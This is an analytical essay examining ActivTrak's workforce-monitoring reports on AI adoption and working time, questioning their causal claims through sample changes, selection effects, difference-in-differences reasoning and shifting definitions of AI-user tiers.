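From 2023 to 2025, the average employee's start time moved from 8:02 to 7:48. Judging by the length of the workday, the finish time moved from about 4:55 to about 4:32. People spent more time at the computer during this shorter day, and productive time remained 95% of screen time. The time when the software counted no activity fell from about 2 hours 16 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes.

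That missing half hour is the best evidence for "denser" work, but it has at least two possible explanations. People may have taken shorter lunches and fewer breaks, which most of them would experience as a more intense day. Or they may have moved some meetings from a conference room to Teams, which would make the day look denser even if the conversations were the same, because productive time covers only screen activity. Such meetings could account for some of the 13 extra minutes of collaboration.

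Productive sessions, which end when someone turns to a non-business activity, became 13% longer, reaching 27 minutes 30 seconds. Focused sessions, which also end when someone starts collaborating or multitasking, became 9% shorter. For example, an analyst who spends 27 minutes moving between a contract, Slack and a spreadsheet has one long productive session and several short focused ones. People seem to have strayed from work less often and switched between work tasks more often.

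### Two different falls of 9%

Focused sessions became 9% shorter, falling from 14 minutes 23 seconds to 13 minutes 7 seconds. This is a different measure from daily focus time, which also fell by 9%, or 23 minutes, among AI users, with no similar fall among non-users. Either measure can change without the other, since four hours of focus can consist of 16 sessions of 15 minutes or 20 sessions of 12.

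Only the daily figure distinguishes AI users from other employees. Landymore used it, but described the lost focus as a consequence of the extra email and chat, which ActivTrak measured in the much smaller subset. ActivTrak has also confused the two figures, as Burleigh did. It wrote in its post about the Mauch interview that AI adopters' focus *sessions* shortened faster than those of other employees, but the report doesn't include that comparison.

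The 23 minutes are also hard to reconcile with the table. AI users made up 80% of employees by 2025. If all of them had lost 23 minutes of focus since 2023 and non-users had lost none, the overall average would have dropped by about 18 minutes, not 4. The figures fit better if people lose the 23 minutes when they start using AI, because those already using it in 2023 would have lost theirs earlier. The share of users grew by 27 percentage points from 2023 to 2025, which would lower the average by about 6 minutes. But ActivTrak lists this result under the full sample and doesn't say which dates it compared.

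The average for "AI users" can fall even if nobody's focus changes, because new people join the group. For example, a company might have 50 AI users who average 4 hours 30 minutes of focus a day and 50 non-users who average 3 hours 30 minutes. If 30 typical non-users start using AI but keep working as before, the AI users' average drops by about 23 minutes, while the non-users' average stays the same.

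That probably isn't what happened here. ActivTrak's previous annual report, *State of the Workplace* (2025), found that AI users had 27 minutes less focus time than non-users. If that also held in this sample, newcomers should have raised the group's average.

### Weekend work

According to ActivTrak's press release, "Weekend work increased more than 40%". The figure refers to how long people worked on the weekends they worked, not the number of people working weekends. ActivTrak's *Benchmark Your Workforce* (2026), a guide for customers, says that the averages describe "a subset of employees who work weekends". It adds that more employees now do so, but neither the guide nor the report gives the number.

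The previous year's report found that 5% of employees worked at least two hours on one or both weekend days in 2024, a 9% increase on 2023, or less than half a percentage point. Prakash (2023), in *Remote work and mass layoffs are creating a 7-day workweek*, also reported 5% for 2022. The share was higher at companies with 1,001 to 5,000 employees (12%), and ActivTrak's *Financial Services Sector Works the Most Weekend Hours* (2025) put it at nearly 10% in financial services.

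A workday that is 9 minutes shorter takes 45 minutes off a five-day week. If the share of employees working weekends was still 5% in 2025, and they all worked both days every weekend, their longer weekend hours would add less than 9 minutes a week averaged over all employees. Even if the share had doubled since 2023, weekend work would add roughly half an hour. ActivTrak writes that this "isn't a story about a small group of workaholics", but 5% of employees is a fairly small group, and the company would need to publish a much higher share to support that statement.

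The weekend averages could also rise while total weekend work falls. Suppose ten people log in on Saturdays, five for 80 minutes and five for five hours. They average 3 hours 10 minutes. If four of the people who work 80 minutes stop logging in, the average rises to 4 hours 23 minutes, though the team works 5 hours 20 minutes less in total each Saturday.

Weekend work may also affect the length of the average workday. Someone who works five nine-hour days and then a five-hour Saturday has a longer week, 50 hours instead of 45, but a shorter average day, 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 9 hours. ActivTrak doesn't say whether its workday average includes weekends, but its help page *Insights Configuration* shows that its dashboards by default count any day of the week with enough productive hours. Too few people work weekends for this to explain the whole 9-minute drop, but it is a reason to be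 wary when the customer guide cites the shorter workday as a sign that the week may not be getting longer.

### Healthy, burned out and disengaged

Several of ActivTrak's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has overloaded people. The share of employees with "healthy" utilization rose from 66% to 75%. The share who were "overutilized" fell from 12% to 7%, and the share at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%. (The post about the Mauch interview mistakenly says burnout risk "dropped to 22%".) The share at risk of disengagement, supposedly from having too little to do, rose from 19% to 23%.

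ActivTrak classifies an employee as healthy if their average productive time is within 20% of the daily goal, according to its product glossary. For a seven-hour goal, the range is 5 hours 36 minutes to 8 hours 24 minutes. People above that range are overutilized and people below it are underutilized. ActivTrak applies the burnout label to people who are overutilized for most of the year, and the disengagement label to those who are underutilized for most of the year.

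The software doesn't measure how employees feel. It would count a claims adjuster who averages eight hours as healthy even if he sleeps badly and dreads Mondays, and a programmer who averages eight and a half hours on a project she loves as at risk of burnout. Altemus, in *Part 5* of the customer guide, nevertheless describes healthy utilization as working "without feeling overworked or under-challenged". Surveys that ask employees about their jobs can give a different impression. Gallup (2026) found that the engagement rate among frequent AI users whose managers actively support AI use was 14 points above the national average.

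The fall in overutilization is still good evidence against one version of the overload claim, that more people are working extremely long days, but it is weak evidence against work becoming more intense within ordinary hours. The insurance clerk who went from 18 complaints a day to 32 would count as healthy both before and after, because her writing time rose only from 6 hours to 6 hours 24 minutes.

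Some of the improvement in "health" is extra screen time. Of the nine-point rise in the healthy group's share, five points correspond to the fall in overutilized employees and four to the fall in underutilized ones, from 22% to 18%. An employee whose productive time rises from 5 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 45 minutes joins the healthy group by working longer at the computer. ActivTrak counts this change as better wellbeing in one part of its report and as amplified work in another.

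The disengagement figure has bigger problems, because low computer hours can mean either spare capacity or a job done mostly away from a computer. Education has by far the highest disengagement risk of any industry, at 64%, and insurance has the lowest, at 14%. The time teachers spend in front of a class instead of a screen is a far more likely explanation for this gap than boredom.

The 23% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 18% who are underutilized. If 23% of employees are below the range for more than three quarters of the year, they alone would make up over 17% of the workforce on an average day, leaving almost no room for anyone else to have a slow week. Many of the 23% may have been part-timers or had short records, and so contributed few days to the daily average. Or ActivTrak may have classified people by their yearly average for one figure and by individual days or weeks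 for the other. In *Part 4* of the guide, Altemus treats the two trends as a real contrast, with fewer people underused at any moment and more of them underused all year. That could be true, but a difference in method could also produce the contrast.

ActivTrak links the fall in burnout risk to the rise in disengagement, arguing that employees become disengaged when managers don't redirect their "freed-up capacity". An individual who moved from one group to the other would usually have gone from more than 8 hours 24 minutes of productive time a day to less than 5 hours 36 minutes. Some people may have had their working day cut by three hours, but it seems more likely that the fall and the rise occurred among different people.

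Employers can also change the boundaries by setting the threshold anywhere from 10% to 80%. ActivTrak's 2025 release on financial services used 30%, under which someone averaging 8 hours 45 minutes counts as healthy rather than overutilized, as they would be under the default.

### What the trends can tell us about AI

Several of these changes began before most employees used AI. Mayer (2023), writing for the human resources association SHRM, reported ActivTrak data showing that the workday shortened by 37 minutes in the year to June 2023. Weekend hours were already growing in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month. At the time, Mauch attributed the growth to layoffs, which left more work for the remaining employees, and to flexible schedules. Prakash reported that some people worked on weekends to avoid video calls. All of these causes could have continued through 2025.

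The people in the sample also changed over time, and the sample differed between reports. The data Mayer described put the average workday at 10 hours in mid-2023, while ActivTrak now gives 8 hours 53 minutes for 2023 as a whole. The 2025 report found that disengagement risk "held steady at 21%" from 2023 to 2024, but the 2026 report puts it at 19% in 2023. Differences in who was included, or how, therefore changed the workday figure by more than an hour and disengagement risk by two points, while the reported trends are nine minutes and four points.

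A change in the mix of remote and office workers in the sample could look like a change in behaviour. In the March 2026 report, remote-first workers spent 43 more minutes a day on collaboration than office-only workers. If the remote-first share of the sample had risen by 30 percentage points and the office-only share had fallen by the same amount, that alone would have produced the 13-minute rise in collaboration. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. ActivTrak could check by repeating the calculation for people it monitored throughout the three years.

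The trends count against the most optimistic predictions about AI. The share of AI users rose from 53% to 80%, and average time at the computer also rose. If AI had already been giving most office workers hours of free time each day, these averages would probably show it. They don't rule out smaller savings, though. Productive time rose by 19 minutes, but without AI it might have risen by 40, or not at all.

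## Whether AI caused the increases

Mauch said in ActivTrak's press release that AI is "increasing the speed and density of how work happens", and Burleigh told *Fortune* readers that the tools "add more time to menial tasks". Both are claims about cause, but ActivTrak measured only a rise in people's recorded time around the date when they adopted AI. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but several other changes could have produced the same figures.

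### The case for AI

Comparing people with their own past controls for any differences between them that stay constant. For example, if fast, ambitious people adopt AI first, they were also fast and ambitious in the six months before they adopted it. Such differences could account for the whole gap in a comparison of AI users with non-users.

Six months is long enough for a busy fortnight or early excitement about a new tool to average out. Most adopters probably kept using AI for much of that time. ActivTrak found that on average 92% of one month's AI users were still using it the next month, and at that rate about 60% of new users would still be using it six months later. ActivTrak also logs activity such as email, so its records don't depend on workers' memory or on their enthusiasm for AI, which may lead them to overstate its time savings in a survey.

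All measured categories rose together, as we would expect if AI leads people to take on more work of every kind. If people had only moved conversations from email to chat, email use would have fallen.

The size of the increases also supports ActivTrak's claim, because a slow trend can't explain them. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are only 180 days apart. Apart from time in AI tools, collaboration grew fastest of the weekday measures in the full sample, rising 34% from 2023 to 2025, or about 8% per half-year. Increases of 104% and 145% are far larger than that. Something must have changed for these people around the time they adopted AI, unless the way ActivTrak recorded or averaged their time produced the jump. Their collaboration time, however, rose only 5%, which is less than the general trend alone would have produced, so AI need not have contributed to that increase.

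### What else changes when people adopt AI

People don't take up a new tool on a random date, and whatever prompted them to try ChatGPT may also have filled their inbox.

People growing into new jobs could explain why every category rose. A new employee at an insurance broker might spend 10 minutes a day on email in her first two months, when she knows few clients, then 20 minutes in the next two months and 30 in the two after that, for a six-month average of 20. If she then starts using ChatGPT and her email time settles at 40 minutes, it has doubled from that average, but it might have done so without ChatGPT. Her time in chat and business software would also rise as colleagues add her to channels and she gets access to more systems. The average person in the full sample appears in the records for only about half of the three years, which suggests that many people joined or left during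 that time. But ActivTrak hasn't said how long the adopters had been in their jobs, so this explanation remains a possibility.

A promotion or a heavier project could increase someone's workload and lead them to start using AI. For example, a solicitor whose email doubles when her firm lands a large merger might start asking ChatGPT to summarize contracts because she can't keep up. ActivTrak's own staff give this idea some support. Altemus wrote that high-performing employees "clearly lead the way" with AI, and ActivTrak's *AI adoption is up. So why is work getting harder?*, the post about Mauch's podcast interview, says that top performers seem to be using AI to do more work. Employers tend to promote such people and give them bigger projects.

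Independent evidence that busy people use AI more is mixed. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly assigned Microsoft's Copilot. Among those who got it, people who had previously spent more time in meetings and in Word used it in more weeks. Each extra weekly hour of online meetings was associated with an increase of about 1.2 percentage points in the share of weeks in which they used Copilot. But people who had read more emails used it slightly less, other things being equal, and all these habits together explained only 12% of the variation. ActivTrak's method also removes long-standing differences like these in how busy people are. So there is direct evidence that frequent AI users differ from their colleagues, but none that the workloads of ActivTrak's adopters were already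 rising when they adopted AI.

How much workers used AI depended more on their employer than on their own habits. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and Dillon and colleagues suspected differences in training and management that they couldn't measure. A company that pushes AI may be changing other things too. It might move expenses, leave requests and appraisals into one online system in the same quarter as it buys ChatGPT licences, and its staff would then spend much longer in business management tools. That would explain the 94% rise in the business management category better than AI does.

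*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use, found that the first US public companies to adopt it were larger and more highly valued than average, and relied more on intangible assets such as software and brands. Such companies may well replace their systems more often. It is unknown whether ActivTrak's 376 companies replaced theirs around the time their staff adopted AI.

Seasonal differences are a weaker explanation, because people adopted AI on different dates. They matter only if many people adopted it at the same time of year, and even then holidays couldn't have doubled any of the measures. In a 180-day period with about 128 weekdays, someone who takes 20 days off in the first period and 5 in the second works 14% more days in the second, which would affect totals but not daily averages. Dillon and colleagues dropped the two weeks around New Year from their analysis for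 this reason.

If ActivTrak compared totals, which it hasn't ruled out, incomplete records could explain the entire increase. Daily averages are safer but can still mislead. For example, if an employer installed the software on office desktops in spring and on laptops in autumn, the records would omit any email staff wrote on their laptops over the summer. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but other researchers have guarded against similar gaps. Ten of the firms in the Copilot study held most of their video meetings in non-Microsoft software, so Dillon and colleagues excluded those firms when they measured meeting time. Otherwise, a person who switched to Teams would have seemed to go from no meetings to several a week.

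### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Researchers can deal with several of these explanations at once by also measuring people who didn't adopt AI. They subtract the change in that group from the change among adopters, which is why they call the method difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose a company's AI adopters go from 30 minutes of email a day to 61, about the same percentage increase as ActivTrak reported. Suppose also that similar colleagues who don't use AI go from 30 minutes to 50 over the same months.

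| Email, minutes per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 30 | 61 | +31 |
| Similar non-adopters | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Difference | 0 | 11 | +11 |

Comparing adopters with non-adopters leaves 11 minutes to attribute to AI, about a third of the increase in the adopters' email time. A manager who saw only the adopters would conclude that AI had doubled their email time. The other 20 minutes could have come from the season, a new email system or a wave of complaints, and the manager doesn't need to know which, as long as the cause affected both groups equally.

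That condition, which researchers call parallel trends, is the weak point of the method. It requires that, without AI, the adopters' time on email would have grown by the same 20 minutes. If adopters were the ones who got promoted, it would have grown by more, and a researcher using this method would attribute the effects of promotion to AI. Choosing non-adopters with the same job and length of service helps, but researchers can't match people on promotions missing from the records.

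The estimate of AI's effect can also depend on whether the researcher compares minutes or percentages. If the non-adopters had risen from 15 minutes to 25, subtracting their 10-minute increase from the adopters' increase would leave 21 minutes to attribute to AI. In percentage terms, the non-adopters would have risen by two thirds. The same rise would take the adopters from 30 minutes to 50, leaving 11 minutes to attribute to AI. Neither method is obviously wrong, so it is better to compare groups that start at similar levels.

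The method can also underestimate AI's effect. If adopters use ChatGPT to write longer and more frequent emails, non-adopters may spend more time reading them. Suppose this accounted for 8 of the non-adopters' 20 extra minutes. Their increase without AI would then have been only 12 minutes, and AI's true effect on adopters would be 19 minutes rather than the estimated 11.

With people adopting on many different dates, researchers usually estimate the effect with an equation. In simplified form it is

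*Y* = *person* + *month* + *β* × *AI* + *error*

where *Y* is someone's email time in a given month, *person* is their usual level, *month* is whatever raised or lowered everybody's email in that month, and *AI* is 1 once they have adopted and 0 before. The estimate of *β* is the effect of AI. Dillon and colleagues used a fuller version that also compares workers within the same firm. ActivTrak's method, as far as the company describes it, accounts for *person* but not for *month*.

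Failing to account for the calendar month can greatly change the estimated effect of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured how many pull requests (proposed code changes) developers at one company opened before and after they adopted AI. Accounting for the calendar month reduced the estimated increase from about 36% to about 15%, so more than half of the apparent effect came from changes that affected everyone.

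The company had introduced a "2x mandate", presumably a demand to double output, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of that sort of pressure to AI. Output there was growing unusually fast, so the same correction would probably reduce ActivTrak's figures by less. The correction also didn't remove the effect. The developers did more after adopting AI, and the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

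ActivTrak published one result with a comparison group. AI users' daily focus time fell by 23 minutes, while non-users' hardly changed. This is better evidence of an effect of AI than the much larger email figure, provided that the same people were in each group throughout, but ActivTrak doesn't say whether they were.

### A few minutes of AI a day

AI tools took up very little of the working day. Their share of total hours in the full sample rose from 0.1% to 0.8% over the three years. Employees spent just under seven hours a day on screen, and 0.8% of that is a little over three minutes; 0.8% of the whole workday is about four. A fifth of employees used no AI, so those who did averaged four or five minutes.

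That is not much AI use to explain a doubling of email. If adopters started with only 10 minutes a day in each of email, chat and business management tools, the increases would total 34 minutes a day, and each minute in ChatGPT would have to cause seven or eight minutes of extra work in those tools. Higher starting points would raise that ratio. Many people in the before-and-after subset also adopted AI earlier in the period, when average use was even lower.

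A few people used AI far more than the average. ActivTrak's "sweet spot" is 7–10% of work hours spent in AI tools, or 29 to 42 minutes of a seven-hour day, but only 3% of users are in that range. How much the 10,584 adopters used AI depends on whom ActivTrak counted. *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026), a commentary by the company's chief executive, put AI users at 43% of 120,620 employees, five months after the March report had put them at 80%. AI use is very unlikely to have nearly halved in that time, so the company probably changed its definition of a user or the period over which it counted them. If the definition of an adopter was loose, many adopters would have barely used AI.

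One reply is that AI use was probably higher than 0.8%, because that figure probably leaves out AI built into other software, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365, which ActivTrak had not started measuring by May 2026. But this omission also weakens the before-and-after comparison, because some "new" adopters may already have been using Copilot.

The better reply is that minutes of AI use are a poor measure of the work it creates. ChatGPT can write a five-page proposal in a minute, and the person who sends it to eight colleagues may spend the afternoon answering their questions. In an article for UC Berkeley's business school about Ranganathan's fieldwork, Counts describes employees who took on a broader range of tasks, often without being asked. If a few minutes of AI use can start a new project, a ratio of one to eight isn't absurd.

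ActivTrak could test whether AI caused the increases by grouping adopters by how much they used it. If AI was the cause, email should have risen more among people who used AI for half an hour a day than among those who used it for 30 seconds. That pattern wouldn't prove AI was responsible, since a demanding project can increase both AI use and email. But if email doubled even among people who barely used AI, AI would be an unlikely cause.

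The March report breaks down only one result, productivity, by how much people used AI. People in the "sweet spot" had the highest productivity of any group, at 95%. If that figure is the share of screen time spent in productive software, it equals the 2025 average for all employees.

### Performing busyness

People who know that software counts their active minutes have a reason to raise the count. Some tap at the keyboard while reading a book at lunch, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. The article also describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, of studies covering more than 23,000 people. He found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but monitored people tended to be more stressed.

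Faked activity is another reason not to treat recorded activity as output, but it doesn't by itself explain an increase. If an employee fakes ten minutes a day both before and after adopting AI, the difference between the two periods stays the same. Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed the research, found that people may work harder when monitoring starts but soon return to their normal routines. For recently monitored staff, that extra effort would make the period before AI adoption look busier and the increase look smaller.

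Trying to look productive could explain ActivTrak's result only if people began doing more of it around the time they adopted AI. That could happen if the same worry caused both. Hale (2026) reported in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that this pressure persists even when AI slows people down. An analyst who fears for her job might, in the same week, start opening ChatGPT every morning and answering every message within a minute. Both habits would appear in the records, but neither would have caused the other.

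TechRadar's *Working hard or hardly working?* describes a survey of 15,842 adults by the company Use.AI, in which 52% said they had sent unnecessary messages or changed their online status just to prove they were working. Among people who used AI widely, 62% said their employers now expected faster replies to email, compared with 38% of those who used it less. If managers expect faster replies because staff have AI, then the extra time spent on email is a real effect of AI, though it comes from managers' expectations and not from the tool. But Use.AI has its own interest in the subject, and its figures don't show whether anyone's behaviour changed after adopting AI, so it is only a possibility that ActivTrak's adopters began doing more to look busy.

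### What ActivTrak had to gain

On 8 April, four weeks after publishing the report, ActivTrak (2026) announced AI Insights, its paid add-on for tracking how staff use AI, and cited the report's figures in the announcement. Altemus's blog post about the findings ends by promoting the same product.

Judging by its later messages, ActivTrak can sell measurement whether AI adds work or removes it. In July, *Productivity Lab Findings* (Altemus, 2026) gave almost the opposite message to the one in March, under the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays". In August, Farris warned of rising AI costs and badly designed workflows, and offered "more visibility" as the answer to both. So ActivTrak's commercial interest doesn't explain why the March figures went up rather than down.

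ActivTrak's report calls its data "unambiguous", but the company's help page for AI Insights says the product measures how AI adoption "correlates" with employees' utilization. The help page's more cautious wording would have suited the report better.

Newport, a computer scientist, had praised the before-and-after method, but a reader of his blog commented that it was "weak" to rely on a company that sells monitoring software. No researcher seems to have published a detailed critique of the study, perhaps because ActivTrak has disclosed too little about its method. ActivTrak's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for those details.

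### What would settle the question

ActivTrak could answer most of these doubts with records it already has. It would need to publish its rule for deciding who counts as an AI adopter and one chart of median minutes of email for each month, from six months before adoption to six months after. The chart would include only people with complete records and would have a second line for non-adopters at the same companies with similar jobs and lengths of service.

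If adopters' email activity was already rising before they started using AI, a new job or a growing workload is the likelier cause. If it jumped in the same month for adopters and non-adopters, the likelier cause is a company-wide or seasonal change. The case for AI would be strong if email activity stayed flat until adoption and then rose only for adopters, with the largest increase among the heaviest AI users. The only other explanation would then be something like a promotion in the same month.

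To rule that out, researchers need differences in adoption that don't come from workers' circumstances at the time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) did this for ChatGPT at home. It used households' browsing from before ChatGPT existed to predict which of them would adopt it, and estimated the effect from those predicted differences, so a sudden change in a household's life couldn't have driven the result.

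More simply, an employer with 200 licences for an AI tool and 400 employees who want it could assign the licences by lot and use ActivTrak's software to record everyone's email use for six months. Promotions, tax seasons and new payroll systems would then affect both groups about equally. Dillon and colleagues ran their Copilot study in much this way, and the people who got the tool spent less time on email.

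## ActivTrak's comparisons of AI users with non-users

ActivTrak's before-and-after table omits the length of the workday, but other reports by the company compare the workdays of AI users and non-users. In October 2026 ActivTrak announced that AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer than non-users. Three months earlier it had reported that the deepest AI users had shorter workdays than more moderate users, and had presented this as evidence against overwork. The two reports grouped people by different rules, which alone could explain the opposite results.

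| Report | People | Companies | Records from | How ActivTrak grouped people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 218,900 | 777 | January 2022 to December 2024 | AI users and non-users |
| March 2026 | 163,638 | 1,111 | January 2023 to December 2025 | Share of work hours in AI tools |
| July 2026 | 120,620 | 1,009 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Stages, based partly on the share of productive time in AI tools |
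| October 2026 | 9,140 | 467 | April to September 2026 | Minutes and sessions of AI use per day |

### Eight extra minutes in the 2025 report

AI users' workdays were 8 minutes longer than non-users', according to ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), the press release for that year's report. AI users also spent 17 more minutes a day collaborating and 8 more multitasking, but 27 fewer on focused work. These three differences add up to about 2 minutes less productive time a day for AI users.

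The differences in collaboration and focus could partly reflect where people work. In ActivTrak's March 2026 report, remote-first workers collaborated for 43 minutes a day more than office-only workers and spent less of their screen time in focus (56% against 64%). If 70% of AI users were remote-first and 30% office-only, and the reverse were true of non-users, location alone would produce the whole 17-minute gap in collaboration and about half the gap in focus. The real split is unlikely to be that uneven, but AI users probably differ from non-users in other ways too.

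Whether people use AI can depend on their job. Aldrete, in *The ActivTrak AI Adoption Maturity Model*, reports that at one ActivTrak customer, a financial services company, 45% of retail banking staff used no AI, compared with 20% of risk management staff, although both groups had access to the same tools. Comparing AI users with non-users at that company therefore partly means comparing risk management staff with retail banking staff, and the two groups' hours may have differed before ChatGPT was released.

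### The 7–10% "sweet spot"

ActivTrak's March 2026 report identified a "sweet spot" of AI use where productivity reached 95%, higher than with lighter or heavier use. This range included 3% of AI users, or roughly 3,900 people if 80% of the full sample used AI. Altemus described it to customers as the habit of "the most productive AI users".

The advantage is probably small. If the 95% is a share of screen time, it matches the average for all employees, so the best group could have been ahead by at most one percentage point, or about four minutes in a seven-hour day.

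The figure could instead be a percentage of the daily goal for productive time, which is seven hours by default. The best group would then have averaged 6 hours 39 minutes, only 3 minutes more than all employees in 2025 but 22 minutes more than all employees in 2023. The difference between years matters because ActivTrak combined all three. Heavy AI use was rare in 2023, so most records in the 7–10% group must come from later, when employees averaged more productive time. Light users would look less productive just because more of their records are older. But the timing of the records can't explain why people above 10% did worse.

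Time in an AI tool also counts as productive if the employer has labeled the tool that way. A copywriter who spends 20 minutes in ChatGPT instead of on news sites raises the productive share of her seven-hour screen day by nearly five percentage points, even if she writes no more. An employer who told staff to spend 7% of their hours in AI tools could therefore improve this measure without getting any more work done.

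### Shorter days for the deepest users

For the July study, ActivTrak followed the same people for three quarters and sorted them into stages. Those with no recorded AI use were at Stage 0. ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) put 27% at Stage 1 ("research assistance"), 14% at Stage 2 ("task execution"), and 2% at Stage 3 ("workflow integration").

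ActivTrak's current glossary defines the stages by three measures: the share of productive time spent in AI tools, the share of workdays with any AI use, and the number of AI sessions a day. None of these measures what people did with AI, although the stage names suggest otherwise. A person who uses AI every workday reaches Stage 3 by spending more than 10% of productive time in it, over more than five sessions a day. Someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute every morning is at Stage 2, while a colleague who uses it for half an hour on four days out of five is at Stage 1.

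AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day, 17 minutes more than non-users. But Stage 3 users' workdays averaged 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes at Stage 2. ActivTrak wrote that deep use of AI "may correlate with work efficiency rather than overwork". Altemus (2026) made a stronger claim in *AI Adoption Maturity 1H 2026*, telling customers that the data suggested "the exact opposite" of a treadmill of overwork.

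A workday that is 19 minutes shorter can still be more intense. If Stage 3 users had the same productive time as AI users in general, they had only 12 minutes a day left for lunch, breaks and anything else away from the screen. Few people work like that, so the two averages probably cover different people or different days. The July workdays are also more than an hour and a half shorter than the 8 hours 44 minutes in the March report, though productive time is almost the same. ActivTrak defines the workday the same way in both places, so it must have changed something in the calculation, such as which days count.

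The company's executives also disagreed about what the July results meant for employers. The share of people with "healthy" utilization was 75% at Stage 2 and 69% among both the deepest users (Stage 3) and non-users (Stage 0). Altemus took the match between Stages 3 and 0 as a sign that deep use doesn't cause burnout, and recommended presenting Stage 3 users as examples to their colleagues. Farris (2026), in *What 120,620 workers reveal about AI maturity*, pointed to the drop after Stage 2 and warned employers against pushing everyone to the deepest level, where "productivity gains stall out". Because Stage 3 users had shorter workdays, many of those outside the healthy range may have worked too few productive hours rather than too many. That would fit Altemus's view that they weren't overworked, but it wouldn't show that they got as much done.

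Aldrete, the company's chief product officer, says that utilization at one customer service organization fell as people moved into Stages 1 and 2 and levelled off at Stage 3. Aldrete calls this a J-curve and compares it to factories' slow adjustment to electricity. The July averages don't show this dip. About 95% of the AI users were at Stages 1 and 2, yet AI users as a whole had more productive time than non-users.

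The 17-minute gap stayed about the same in all three quarters. Altemus called this proof that the gains were "structural" and not a passing novelty. It is evidence against a novelty effect, but lasting differences between jobs would also produce a steady gap. The July data allow a better test, because around 18% of AI users, several thousand people, stopped using it from one quarter to the next. If AI was adding productive time to their days, their productive time should have fallen after they stopped, compared with that of people who kept using it.

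### Up to 90 minutes longer

The October study covered only "knowledge workers", people with mainly desk-based jobs. AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used AI, which was 48 to 90 minutes longer than non-users' average of 7.6 hours. As Tech Times UK pointed out, these figures include breaks and other gaps, so they don't mean that people did 90 more minutes of work.

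Mauch said that AI "contributes to longer workdays", which is a causal claim. Gil (2026) offers three possible explanations in the Gizmodo article *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*: people with long days are more likely to adopt AI, AI encourages people to take on more, or sorting through poor AI output takes time. The first is selection, and a small amount of it can produce a gap this size. If a fifth of non-users worked four-hour days and the rest worked eight and a half hours, non-users would average 7.6 hours, though most of them would work about as long as some AI users.

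Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, also recorded 18 more minutes of after-hours work than non-users. But after-hours work made up almost the same share of the day in both groups, 32.3% for heavy users and 31.9% for non-users. For non-users, that is about 2 hours 25 minutes outside scheduled hours in a workday of just over seven and a half hours. Few office workers regularly work that much outside their agreed hours, so the schedules in the software probably often don't match those hours. The extra 18 minutes is therefore weak evidence of evening work.

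### Switching, focus and built-in AI

Heavy users switched applications 1.1 times an hour and non-users 0.95 times, a difference of about 15%. Over an eight-hour day, that is only about one more switch. The measure must leave out most ordinary movement between windows, since many office workers go from email to chat to a spreadsheet several times an hour.

Uninterrupted focus sessions averaged 37.8 minutes among heavy users and 48.2 among light users, who spent less than 10 minutes a day in AI tools. The average in the March report was 13 minutes, about a third of the heavy users' figure. The newer averages may be higher because they leave out short sessions, as ActivTrak's newer glossary gives blocks of at least 30 minutes as an example of what can count as focused time. Leaving out shorter sessions would raise the average for everyone and could hide part of the difference between the groups,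 because someone who mostly focuses for ten minutes at a time would have few sessions counted.

How often people switched between applications depended much more on the type of AI tool than on how much they used AI. Tech Times UK reported that people with AI built into their main work application switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used AI in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. ActivTrak calls the extra effort of moving between applications a "swivel-chair tax". The idea is sensible, since copying a paragraph from Word into ChatGPT and back takes at least two switches, while using a built-in assistant takes none.

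But people with built-in AI also switched less than people who used no AI at all, which suggests that their jobs were different. A programmer who works all day in one code editor would seldom switch, with or without an assistant inside it, while a recruiter who works across a calendar, a candidate database and a dozen websites would switch constantly. To find out how much extra switching a browser tool causes, an employer could measure the same staff before and after moving them to a built-in one.

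Another study of computer records, *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use* (2026), suggests that the order of events matters. It analyzed 103 million application events and also found that people used AI on more fragmented days, but after using it they kept to fewer applications and stayed in them longer. A project manager might use ChatGPT during a chaotic morning to turn scattered notes into a plan, then spend an hour working through it. ActivTrak's daily averages would link her AI use with the chaos but would not show the calmer hour that followed.

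### How tier rules can reverse the result

Classifying users by minutes of AI use tends to fill the top tier with people who work long days. If two people each spend 10% of their productive time in AI tools, one with six productive hours a day uses AI for 36 minutes, and one with nine uses it for 54. Only the second passes October's 45-minute mark and can count as a heavy user, even though both rely on AI to the same degree.

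July's rule has the opposite effect because it depends partly on AI's share of the workday. Forty minutes of AI use is 11% of a six-hour day, which is enough for Stage 3, but only 7% of a nine-hour day. The table below applies both rules to four invented workers who each use AI in six sessions every workday.

| Worker | Productive day | Time in AI | Share of day | July tier | October tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
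| Ana | 6 h | 36 min | 10% | Stage 2 | Regular |
| Ben | 9 h | 54 min | 10% | Stage 2 | Heavy |
| Chloe | 6 h | 40 min | 11% | Stage 3 | Regular |
| Dev | 9 h | 40 min | 7% | Stage 2 | Regular |

Under the July rule, only Chloe is in the top tier. She works six hours, while the three people at Stage 2 average eight, so deep users appear to work two hours less a day. Under the October rule, only Ben is in the top tier. He works nine hours, while the other three average seven, so heavy users appear to work two hours more. Both results come from the same four people, and AI hasn't changed the hours of any of them.

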